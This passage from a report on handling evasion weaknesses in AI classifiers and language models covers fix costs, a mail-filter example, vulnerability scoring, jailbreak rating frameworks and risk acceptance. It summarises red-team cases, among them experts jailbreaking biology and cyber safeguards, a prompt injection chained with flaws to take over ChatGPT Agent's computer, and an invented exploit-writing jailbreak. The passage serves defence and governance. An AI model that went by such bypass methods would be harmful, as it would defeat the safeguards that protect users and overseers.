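CaMeL needs a policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. The privileged model also needs a description of each tool's output format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job, but someone has to update them whenever a tool changes.

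A control can also disappear without any change to the model. If the bank's payments team raises the review threshold from $10,000 to $50,000 to shorten the queue, the largest loss from a single wrong approval grows fivefold. The fraud model's owner may never learn of the change unless the record of the accepted risk lists the threshold and the person who maintains it.

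## How do the fixes compare in cost and time?

The mail provider could block the red team's file this afternoon, have a detector running next week and release a retrained filter in six weeks. The provider will probably do more than one of these, so it needs to know how much each costs, how soon each starts to help and how long each keeps helping.

### Time to bypass and response time

Attackers will eventually get past almost any filter they probe every day. The AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, proposed two measures for such systems in *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, its comments to NIST on the agency's AI risk management framework. Time to bypass is how long it takes someone to find a way past a model, and response time is how long the owner then takes to deal with the bypass.

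If attackers need a long time to bypass a fix, the next scheduled retraining will probably come first. Suppose they are equally likely to find a bypass on any given day and need 90 days on average. A provider that retrains every 30 days has a 28% chance of a bypass before the next release. With quarterly retraining, the chance is 63%.

If the provider takes 42 days to close each bypass, attackers have a working method for 42 of every 132 days, or 32% of the time. Closing each one in five days would reduce that to 5%, but only if the provider notices the bypass immediately. If it takes 30 days to notice and five to respond, attackers have a working method 28% of the time, so faster repairs alone achieve little.

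According to the AI Village's comments, a malware model keeps its low false positive rate for as long as it is in use, because harmless files change slowly. After a few months, however, it starts to miss many more attacks, which the AI Village takes as a sign that a bypass has spread. Malware models therefore need retraining about once a month, and spam models perhaps once a week. These figures are rough because they come mostly from practitioners' experience.

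In its comments, the AI Village claims that adversarial training can reduce the time it takes to bypass a malware model. It gives no measurements, and image classifiers clearly gain from such training. Both could be true, because image tests set in advance what the attacker may change, while malware authors can look for a change that the training left out. The comments favour features that are hard to fake. By 2018, Facebook's spam model relied on how users behaved and ignored the content of messages.

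Regular retraining can also stop an attack from working. Raff and colleagues suggest that even quarterly retraining does this to some extent, because the attacker has been studying a model that is no longer in use. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) examines a network intrusion detector that retrains every day. An attack takes at least a day or two to prepare, so the attacker's knowledge of the detector is out of date by the time the attack is ready. This works only if the attack depends on details that retraining changes. Adding ordinary prose to a malicious document depends on few such details, and the ring attack in Go needed only slight changes to keep working after several rounds of retraining.

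For language models, testers usually measure time to bypass in hours of skilled work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert bypassed the first model's safeguards on biological misuse in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Bypassing the second model's took over seven hours and required a new method. The time also varies widely among current models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker puts it at about 30 minutes for some providers and five hours for others.

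Seven hours is still only a day's work, but an attacker may not get to finish it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by the end of a long series of tests, AISI's experts set off many automatic warnings while developing an attack. OpenAI had switched off account bans for them, but an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing the attack.

The same post describes the fastest repair among the documented cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its testers combined the flaws with a prompt injection and took control of that computer in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI doesn't say what it changed, but the attack needed both flaws and the prompt injection, so repairing one ordinary software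 flaw might have been enough.

Fix times are easy to misread unless the owner says when timing starts and stops. BlackBerry Cylance fixed its servers three days after the public disclosure, but customers' computers still needed an update. Fable 5 returned 19 days after its suspension, but that period included talks with the government as well as work on the classifier. A mail provider could sensibly measure from the red team's report until the fix protects every mailbox.

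### The fixes side by side

The table applies when the owner can change both the model and the system around it. Entries marked D are based on a documented case or experiment, and those marked J are judgements based on how the fix works. The documented cases are few and come from very different organisations, so the table is more useful for ranking the fixes than for setting a budget.

| Fix | Time to first release | Main cost | Effect on normal users | Teams needed | Retest effort | How long the benefit lasts |
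|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reported input | Hours (J) | Writing and reviewing rules (J) | Very small if the rule is narrow (J) | Security (J) | Hours (J) | Until attackers change the wording (D) |
| Detection layer | 19 days for Fable 5 (D); days for a ready-made product (J) | Handling false alarms (J) | More refusals or delays (D) | Security, operations, support (J) | Days to weeks, attacking model and detector together (J) | Often short once attackers know the design (D) |
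| Retraining | Three days for Cylance's servers, with other changes (D); usually weeks or months (J) | Generating attacks and training on them (D) | Often more errors on normal inputs (D) | Machine learning, data, security (J) | Weeks, including a fresh attack (J) | A few months for malware models (D) |
| Ensemble | Weeks or months (J) | Running and maintaining every model (D) | Delays if one model is slow (J) | Machine learning, operations (J) | Weeks, repeated when any model changes (J) | Short if the models share weaknesses (D) |
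| Change to the system | One business day for ChatGPT Agent (D); months for a redesign (J) | Engineering work and lost functions (D) | Extra steps, or tasks that stop working (D) | Product, operations, security, support (J) | Days to weeks, on the whole system (J) | Years, if nobody removes the control (J) |

The fast repairs drew on unusual resources. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Most owners can't reassign staff on that scale. Raff and colleagues cite interviews at 28 companies, only six of which were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

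Estimates of how much computing retraining takes vary widely. Raff and colleagues write that a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing to train as an ordinary one. Shafahi and colleagues measured a factor of about seven with the network and photographs held the same. The larger estimate might include bigger models, extra data and failed attempts, but Raff and colleagues don't break it down. An owner should budget separately for finding new attacks, which in the Go study took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

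Owners also tend to leave too little time for the retest. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar et al., 2020), the source of the 28 interviews, found no clear way to confirm that a patched model performed as well as the old one and no longer had its weakness. Methods have improved since then, but they take a lot of work. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing for its biological safeguards in 2025. Its exchange with AISI ran from May to August, with roughly weekly meetings and more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

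Setup problems can also keep a retest from showing whether a fix worked. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then made several updates, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

The last column is the least certain. A defence designed for one specific problem may last much longer than the table indicates. Raff and colleagues mention one such defence for image classifiers that stayed effective for several years, though Raff helped develop it.

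### What the fixes would cost the mail provider

All the prices in this example are invented. Suppose each malicious file that gets past the filter costs the provider €200 on average. Most do no harm because nobody opens them, but a few lead to expensive break-ins. If the filter misses 30 such files a day, the provider loses €6,000 a day.

A detector can be live in five days. It catches 21 of the 30 files, which saves €4,200 a day. It also raises about 1,020 alarms a day, nearly all false, which take analysts about 85 hours to check. At €24 an hour, the reviews cost about €2,000, so the net saving is about €2,200 a day. At €50 an hour, the reviews would cost more than the detector saves.

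Retraining takes six weeks, costs €150,000, and cuts the share of altered files that get past the filter from 60% to 25%. The filter then misses 12.5 files a day instead of 30, which saves €3,500.

Together, the two fixes save less than the sum of their separate savings, because the detector can't catch a file that the retrained filter has already blocked. Adding the savings counts some files twice and gives €7,700 a day, which is more than the provider is losing. The table shows the actual daily costs, excluding the €150,000.

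| Arrangement | Missed files | Losses | Reviews | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 30 | €6,000 | €0 | €6,000 |
| Detector only | 9 | €1,800 | €2,000 | €3,800 |
| Retrained filter only | 12.5 | €2,500 | €0 | €2,500 |
| Both | 3.75 | €750 | €2,000 | €2,750 |

After retraining, the detector saves only €1,750 a day. The reviews still cost about €2,000, because the false alarms come from harmless mail, and the volume of that hasn't changed. The detector was well worth having before the retraining, but the provider should now switch it off.

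Retraining and then retiring the detector costs €2,500 a day, €1,300 less than relying on the detector alone. At that rate, the provider recovers its €150,000 in about 116 days. Because the detector would already be running, comparing retraining with no fix at all would give a misleadingly short payback period of 43 days.

The provider recovers the full amount only if the retrained filter holds up for those 116 days. If attackers get back to the old pass rate of 60% after 90 days, the provider switches the detector on again and its daily cost returns to €3,800. By then retraining has saved €117,000, which leaves a loss of €33,000. According to the AI Village, malware models start missing attacks after a "few months", which is close to 116 days, so the project could either save or lose money.

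A small rise in false positives would also make retraining hard to justify financially. If the retrained filter blocks another 0.1% of harmless attachments and each one costs the provider €1 in complaints and delays, the daily saving drops from €1,300 to about €300, and the payback period rises to about 500 days.

A second round should cost much less, though, because the provider can reuse its program for generating altered files. If the next round costs €40,000 and achieves the same reduction, it will pay for itself in 31 days. A provider that expects to retrain regularly should therefore judge the first project partly as an investment in later ones.

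The result also depends on how the provider checks the alarms. If it already has an isolated environment, one machine can open a day's flagged files in about 17 hours, and running the detector costs almost nothing. The detector is then worth keeping after retraining. Retraining becomes less attractive because it saves only €1,050 a day more than the detector alone and takes 143 days to pay back.

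### The usual order

For most findings, these numbers suggest the following order:

1. **Contain.** On the first day, the provider blocks the reported file and obvious copies. If people are already using the attack, it may also hold attachments of that type for a few hours.

2. **Detect.** The detector starts work on day five. Until the retrained filter is ready on day 42, it saves a net €2,200 a day, or €81,400 in total. It is worth buying for those 37 days alone if it costs less than that to buy and install.

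3. **Retrain at the next planned release.** The regression tests and staged release will happen then anyway, so the provider doesn't pay for them twice. OpenAI released its retrained Atlas model together with changes to the surrounding safeguards, which also saves a round of testing.

4. **Retest.** The provider tests the retrained filter with the detector switched off as well as on. Otherwise it can't tell which of them stopped an attack.

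5. **Retire what no longer pays.** The provider switches off the detector and removes old blocking rules that have stopped matching anything.

People tend to forget the last step because nobody complains about a detector that is still running. But it is also easy to retire a control too soon. The detector costs only €250 a day more than it saves, so it would be worth keeping if the number of altered files, the share that pass or the damage per file were 15% higher.

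The retest therefore needs to show whether more than about 28.6% of altered files get past the filter, because above that rate the detector pays for itself. In a test with 1,000 files, a measured rate of 25% means that the true rate is probably between 22% and 28%, which is just below the threshold. With 300 files the range is about 20% to 30%, so the provider can't tell whether to keep the detector. The rate also has to come from an adaptive test, or the provider may retire the detector when it still needs it.

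As a compromise, the provider could keep the detector running on a random 5% of the mail. This costs €100 a day in reviews and saves about €88 by stopping altered files. The detector would catch about three of these files a week, or about seven if attackers regained their old pass rate. That increase would give the provider reason to suspect a new bypass within a few weeks. Noticing a bypass sooner can matter more than the speed of the repair.

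### When to change the order

The calculation averages losses, which makes sense for thousands of small incidents but not for one that could kill many people. When a single missed attack could be catastrophic, the detector has to be in place before release, as Fable 5's broad biology filter was. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. If a serious bypass of the detector appears after release, the owner can't wait for the next planned version to fix it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed how serious they are.

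When a developer publishes a model's weights, UK AISI points out that it can no longer patch weaknesses in the copies people run. Users can also switch off any separate monitor, so retraining and testing have to happen before release. Software on customers' computers is a milder case because the owner can send updates, but attackers can still study each version in private for as long as they like.

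Sometimes a change to the system should come before the detector. Suppose the mail provider can strip scripts from attachments within a week, and this prevents 90% of the damage, leaving losses of €600 a day. The detector would save €420 of that but still cost €2,000 in reviews, and retraining would save €350 and take over 400 days to pay back, so neither is worth buying. But the provider also has to count the cost of the forms that stop working, and if many customers depend on them, the original order may be better.

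If no quick containment exists, retraining should start immediately rather than wait for a planned release. Containment can be unavailable when an attack looks so much like normal use that any rule or detector would block too many honest users. In its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic treats the lack of a near-term fix as a possible reason to raise the severity.

An owner who decides against retraining should repeat the calculation periodically. Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to build robust models now, but they still recommend including robustness in the long-term plan. As a company closes its other security gaps, fooling the model may become the easiest way in. At 100 altered files a day instead of 50, the detector would be worth keeping alongside the new filter, and the mail provider's retraining project would pay back in about 71 days.

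## How should a finding be rated, and who should decide?

The mail provider's cost comparison is useful only if someone has read the red team's finding, understands how serious it is and has the authority to spend €150,000. Many findings never reach such a person. The security team's scoring system may give a finding the wrong priority, or nobody may know who is responsible for it.

### What software scoring leaves out

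Security teams already have tools for tracking and ranking software flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), which the US non-profit MITRE leads, gives known flaws unique identifiers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning also got CVE identifiers.

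An identifier usually points to particular versions of a product. A scanner that finds an old version of a web server can look up its known flaws and alert the administrator to install a newer one. Spring and colleagues observe that this work depends more on the identifiers than on the flaws themselves. When a US government rule requires agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which only includes flaws that have a CVE identifier.

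Evasion doesn't fit this system well because most remedies for it are mitigations rather than fixes. In security terms, a fix removes the faulty code or retires the system, while a mitigation only reduces the harm. If the retrained mail filter still lets 25% of altered files through, the provider can't name a version in which the flaw is gone.

It can also be unclear who has to act. A flaw may lie in the settings of one machine, in one program, in a protocol that many programs follow, or in an underlying algorithm. When a protocol is at fault, a single identifier can cover every program that uses it, making clear that the protocol's designers have to repair it. But CERT/CC's general warning about neural networks, VU#425163, concerns gradient descent, an algorithm for which no company is responsible. Spring and colleagues think the last algorithm-level flaw in ordinary computing was probably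 in MD5, a cryptographic function, when attacks on it became practical in 2008. Security teams therefore have little practice with such flaws.

Even counting the flaws is difficult. The CVE rules allow a flaw its own identifier only if it can be fixed independently of other flaws. Suppose the red team gets past the mail filter once by adding text and once by adding formatting. The number of flaws depends on whether a fix for the first also stops the second, and the provider won't know that until it has tried one.

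NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and models, argues against giving CVE identifiers to individual models in almost all cases. It says attackers can subject any openly accessible model to adversarial queries, so an identifier would only restate a known class of attack. That describes VU#425163 well, but an identifier would have been useful for the Cylance bypass, which exploited a bias in one product. The company changed that product, and customers needed to know whether their version had the update. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, supports using the ordinary disclosure process for learning systems, partly because too many organisations adopt these systems without knowing about their weaknesses.

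CVSS can give the same evasion finding two defensible scores, depending on which damage the analyst counts. In version 3.1, the base score combines the ease of an attack with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. An analyst who counts only the damage to the mail filter, a limited loss of integrity, gets 5.3 (medium). One who counts the possible takeover of the computer after a recipient opens the file gets 8.8 (high).

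Neither score includes the attack success rate. The closest CVSS metric is attack complexity, and rating it high instead of low would lower the 8.8 to 7.5. A retrained filter that cut the success rate from 60% to 25% could easily have the same score as the old one.

### Rating by consequence

Microsoft (2023) extended its own severity classes to cover AI systems. It puts evasion, which it calls input perturbation, in the same category as prompt injection and rates both by their effect on security:

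| What the attack allows | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stealing another user's data or using their privileges, without any action by that user | Critical |
| The same, but the user has to do something, such as click | Important |
| Only influencing the model's output | Content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |

Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is. The mail finding would be rated "important" because the recipient has to open the file. A team can reach that rating in minutes and explain it to people who know nothing about machine learning.

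The classes work less well for fraud. Someone who fools a bank's credit model gets a loan without touching another user's data or account, so read literally, the attack would be classed as a content-related issue. In Microsoft's older guidance, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) recognise that an evasion attack need not involve unauthorised access. A bank that uses the newer classes should add a row for direct financial loss.

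### Rating by what the attacker gains

A jailbreak may give someone a dangerous new ability or only an answer they could have found with a search engine. In early July 2026, after its dispute with the US government over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale meant to distinguish the two. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that the aim was to help companies and governments discuss such risks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners drafting it.

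The Anthropic draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Reviewers score each one on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the method into a working attack.
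- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the method.

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it, for example because a single output is dangerous enough to need its own response or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

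How much capability a jailbreak adds depends on when it happens. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Finding it with a jailbroken model today adds nothing, because every scanner detects it.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI developers support, released version 1.0 of a very similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. It also covers cyberattacks and has four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 3. These are the two ends of each, as described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*:

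| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target only | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the method up |

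The first two dimensions measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework combines them into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but the developer should handle it through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

The framework is still a draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks.

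### Rating an invented jailbreak

Suppose a researcher reports a way of wording requests that gets a language model to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The developer prepares 40 exploit-writing tasks. The model completes 30 with no safeguards and 18 when jailbroken, while the best tool that attackers can already get completes 12. A rating under the Forum's framework might then go as follows.

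1. **Capability gain: 1.** The jailbreak adds six tasks to the 12 that attackers could already do. Removing the safeguards entirely would add 18. The jailbreak therefore gives an attacker about a third of what the safeguards were holding back.

2. **Capability scope: 2.** The method works on routers, web servers and office software, so it isn't limited to one target. But it fails when the user asks for other things, such as malware that spreads by itself.

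3. **Ease of deployment: 1.** The user has to correct the model several times per task and needs to recognise when an exploit is wrong.

4. **Ease of discovery: 1.** The researcher needed three weeks and €2,000 in usage fees, but no special access. Nobody has published the method.

The severity scores total 3 out of 6 and the likelihood scores total 2 out of 6. A high overall rating would be hard to justify with so little capability gain. The developer can probably include the fix in its next planned update.

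The rating could rise within a day if someone posts the method online with a script that corrects the model automatically. Both likelihood scores would then rise to 3 and the total would go from 5 to 9, although the model hasn't changed. The rating can also fall if a free tool appears that completes 20 of the tasks, because the capability gain drops to zero. The developer should still check which tasks the tool and the jailbroken model can each do, because the model's 18 might include one serious exploit that the tool can't write.

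Other scales would treat the same jailbreak differently. In the formula from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is

10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

where V is the share of developers affected, M is the share of models, R is the share of subjects to which the method transfers, and F is how faithful the answers are to the request. If the method works on two of five developers, three of ten models and one of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, it scores 4.85. The formula has no term for capability gain, so the new free tool would make no difference. This suits someone who wants to know how widely a trick works, but it tells a government little about the danger.

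### Developers grading their own failures

The comparison tool largely determined the score in that example. If the developer had chosen a weaker tool that completed only four tasks, the jailbreak would have covered 14 of the 26 tasks the safeguards were blocking, and a score of 2 would have been reasonable. The developer also chose the tasks, and it has an obvious interest in a low rating.

The developers also wrote the scales used to rate findings. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic's draft gives decisive weight to the kind of argument the company had just made in its own defence, that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. That argument may well be right, but someone other than the developer should choose the comparison.

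Outsiders can't do all of this alone, because usually only the developer can run its model without safeguards. A reasonable split would be for the developer to provide access and an outside body to choose the tasks and comparison tools and publish the score.

Some outside evidence already exists, such as the cost estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which don't depend on a developer's opinion of its own model. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that most public safety data still comes from developers' own tests. Gray Swan, which runs the tracker, says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, though it also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

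Outside researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI had tried 1,500 ready-made attacks on the same model without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic now accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws.

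A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, which changes over time. If one developer releases a poorly protected model, jailbreaks of other developers' models add less, so their ratings fall. The lower ratings may be correct, since attackers could use the weaker model instead. But if developers fix only highly rated jailbreaks, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them. Developers should therefore record both a jailbreak's capability gain and everything it lets an attacker do, including what other models already allow.

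Neither scale is designed for a malware or fraud classifier. The mail provider can use Microsoft's classes for a quick first rating and then estimate the loss in money. At €6,000 a day, its finding costs about €2.2 million a year. The provider should also state the worst plausible single incident, because an average of €200 per file does not show the rare break-in that could cost millions.

### Whose job is it?

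A good rating achieves little if nobody has to act on it. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who build machine-learning systems or prepare their data. The researchers recruited participants through the freelance marketplace Upwork without mentioning security, to avoid mainly attracting people already interested in the subject. Interviews lasted 80 minutes on average and covered participants' training, their projects, general security and finally attacks on models.

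Nearly half of the participants didn't know about such attacks, and only one had implemented a defence. None monitored a model for attacks. When the interviewers asked who was responsible for protecting models, different participants named security programmers, web developers, IT staff and the company's owner. One replied, "It's not my problem, actually". Only one participant knew of a dedicated team.

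The teams also had little contact with each other. Data scientists often didn't know how colleagues had collected the data, and data engineers didn't know how the models would use it. A manager at a bank described the information security team as "relatively isolated" and said they had never worked on a project together.

This separation led to mistakes about risk. One participant's company offered its models to customers over the internet, so an ordinary customer could have submitted adversarial examples, but he believed that only someone who had broken into the company's servers could do so. The bank manager assumed that the security team's existing protections would also cover attacks on the models. Each side can easily think the other has dealt with the problem.

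Mink and colleagues don't claim their sample is representative. Many participants worked on things like sales forecasts, which few people have reason to attack, so the lack of defences may sometimes have been sensible. The one participant who routinely dealt with attacks worked in the defence sector. Freelancers may also know less than permanent staff about who is responsible for what. Still, the interviews show how a finding can get lost between competent teams. Mink and colleagues recommend appointing people within machine-learning teams to speak up for security.

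### From the red team to an executive

The mail provider can avoid this by deciding in advance who handles a finding. The deadlines and amounts below are invented, and a hospital or a developer of powerful language models would need much shorter deadlines. All deadlines run from the day the red team reports the finding.

| Who | What they decide | Deadline | When to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Whether the attack works, on which class of inputs and under what conditions | Day 0 | Criminals already use the attack, or it could endanger people |
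| Triage, by the security staff on duty | Whether they can reproduce it, its first rating, and who owns the model | Day 1 | Nobody accepts ownership, or the red team disputes the rating |
| Model owner and head of security | Immediate containment, a confirmed rating, and which fixes to cost | Day 3 | Expected losses exceed €100,000 a year, or the two disagree |
| Head of engineering | Budget, staff and order of fixes | Day 5 | Expected losses exceed €1 million a year, or the retest fails |
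| Executive | Whether the service keeps running, and how much remaining risk is tolerable | Day 10 | The harm falls on outsiders, or the law requires a report |
| Outside body | Depends on its powers | Set by law or agreement | – |

A serious finding shouldn't spend days at each level. The mail finding costs more than €1 million a year, so the triage staff should tell the executive on the first day while the others work out the options. In an emergency, the model owner should be able to block a file type for a few hours without asking anyone.

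The model owner and the head of security decide together, because the owner knows what a fix would do to normal mail and the head of security knows how attackers behave. They also need to check that they mean the same thing by "threat". Spring and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers usually state what an attacker is allowed to do, while security staff investigate what attackers actually do. For example, a researcher might limit the attacker to small changes to an input, but someone who can edit a file can usually change all of it.

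The provider should decide how senior the decision-maker must be based on today's losses, not the losses it expects after a fix. Otherwise a team could keep a decision to itself by promising a good result. If the retest confirms that only 25% of altered files pass, the expected loss drops to about €910,000 a year, and the head of engineering can take over the decision.

The red team reports the weakness and retests the fix, but it does not decide whether to accept the risk. It doesn't run the service or pay for the losses, and it knows little about the broken forms and support costs it would have to weigh. It must be free to say that a fix has failed even after everyone else wants to close the ticket. For the same reason, anyone who handles the finding should be able to raise its rating, but lowering it should require a written reason and a reply from the red team.

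An outside body may be necessary when the people at risk have no say in the company's decision. CERT/CC can coordinate the response if other vendors' products share the weakness. For the most capable language models, the outside body might be a government institute such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's new safeguards.

### A decision memo

The executive at the mail provider needs a one-page memo that someone with no background in machine learning can follow. The memo should omit the text that fools the filter, because many people may read the memo. In this example, the €30,000 cost of installing the detector is an invented figure, and all days are counted from approval.

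**To:** Chief operating officer

**From:** Owner of the mail filter; head of security

**Weakness class:** The filter gives too much weight to ordinary text and formatting, which anyone can add to a malicious file.

In the red team's test, 600 of 1,000 altered files passed on the first try, and all of them still ran. The testers knew nothing about the model and needed less than an hour per file. An estimated 30 such files reach customers each day, at a cost of €6,000. That estimate assumes 50 altered files a day, which nobody can count directly. If the method spreads, the number could rise to 500.

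**Options:**

| Option | Ready | One-off cost | Losses and reviews per day | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reported text only | Day 1 | Negligible | About €6,000 | Attackers can change the text |
| Add a detector | Day 5 | €30,000 | €3,800 | About 1,000 false alarms a day |
| Retrain the filter | Day 42 | €150,000 | €2,500 | May block more harmless files |
| Add a detector, retrain, then switch the detector off | Days 5 and 42 | €180,000 | €3,800, then €2,500 | Depends on the retest |
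| Remove scripts from all attachments | Day 7 | Not yet known | €600, plus the cost of broken forms | Affects about 30,000 attachments a day |

We recommend blocking the reported text now, installing the detector and retraining the filter. The red team will then attack the new filter with the detector off. If fewer than 28.6% of altered files pass, we recommend switching the detector off.

The head of security disagrees and would remove scripts from attachments instead. This would save €1,900 a day compared with the retrained filter, before counting the cost of broken forms. It is therefore cheaper to run if each affected attachment costs less than about six cents. Customer support expects a higher cost but has no figures. A two-week trial with 1% of customers would help measure it.

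A decision is needed by Friday on whether to approve €180,000 and the trial or choose another option. Approval also means accepting about €170,000 in losses and review costs before the new filter is ready, and it requires naming the person who will answer for that risk and sign the acceptance record.

The dissent is useful because it gives the executive a number to check. The head of security should write it personally, since a summary by the other side could easily leave out the six cents. The memo also includes the cost of the waiting period, which people tend to forget once they have approved a fix. Each day's delay in approving the detector costs the provider about €2,200 in lost savings, or about €66,000 for another month of analysis.

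## When is accepting the risk defensible, and what must the record say?

Even if the mail provider's chief operating officer approves everything in the memo, there will still be a risk to accept. Altered files will keep getting through for the 42 days before the new filter is ready, and about a quarter of them may get past it afterwards. Accepting that risk means deciding to run the service anyway, knowing the likely harm, and signing a record that gives the reasons and an end date.

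Many organisations keep running a weak model without deciding to. Suppose the retraining slips from day 42 to day 120 because the engineers keep getting more urgent work. With the detector running, each day of delay costs €1,300 more than the retrained filter would, or about €100,000 in total. Nobody approved that expense, and the open ticket makes it look as if someone is fixing the weakness. A delay is reasonable if a plan sets out tasks, money and dates, and someone has accepted the risk until the work is done.

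Leaving the red team's report unanswered is worse than delay, because it will be impossible to tell later whether anyone weighed the danger or even read about it.

Someone can also close the ticket by relabelling the weakness as expected behaviour. The provider could write in its documentation that the filter isn't meant to catch files with added text. Even if that's true, 30 malicious files a day would still reach customers. Sometimes the label is correct, such as when a tester gets a chatbot to insult the tester and nobody else can see it. Whoever applies the label should still have to estimate the harm.

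### What the rules ask for

NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, which US federal agencies use to authorise their computer systems, makes a senior official accountable for deciding whether the risk of running a system is acceptable. The official receives a package with a summary, the security and privacy plan, the assessment reports, and a plan of action and milestones, which lists the weaknesses the agency intends to repair, with tasks, resources and completion dates. Under SP 800-37, which sets out the framework in full, only this official can accept a risk, and the official can't delegate the decision.

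A weakness that the official accepts needs no entry in the plan of action, but it stays in the assessment report and the agency has to monitor it. When assessors recheck a repaired system, they add their new results and leave the original ones unchanged. The mail provider should likewise keep the old 60% in its records next to the new 25%, because the old figure shows how high the rate could climb again.

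An authorisation normally has an end date. Agencies may drop the date if their monitoring is good enough for the authorising official to keep reviewing the risk at set intervals. Few owners of a learned filter could honestly claim their monitoring is that good for evasion, because a successful attack raises no alarm.

The MANAGE function of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which covers responding to risks, lists acceptance as a possible response, along with mitigating, transferring or avoiding a risk. It also calls for documenting the residual risks to the businesses that acquire an AI system and to the people who use it. Following NIST's advice does not guarantee protection in court. Vassilev and colleagues state that their NIST taxonomy of attacks creates no legal standard, requirement or defence.

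The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control the ones they can't remove, and end up with a residual risk they judge acceptable. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

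These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of 2 August 2028. The mail filter probably isn't a high-risk system. A bank's credit model usually is, although the Act makes an exception for models that detect financial fraud.

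In April 2026, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. A bank that still cites SR 11-7 in an acceptance record is relying on withdrawn guidance. The new guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

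The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it applies to a learned fraud model but not to a bank's chatbot. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, announces a request for information on how banks use AI, including both excluded kinds.

When a bank urgently needs a model before validation is finished, the Federal Reserve and its partners recommend paying closer attention to the model's limitations, informing the people concerned, and adding controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. The same steps make sense for a model with a known evasion weakness.

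### Conditions for signing

These rules leave a lot to judgement. In practice, an acceptance is defensible if it meets five conditions.

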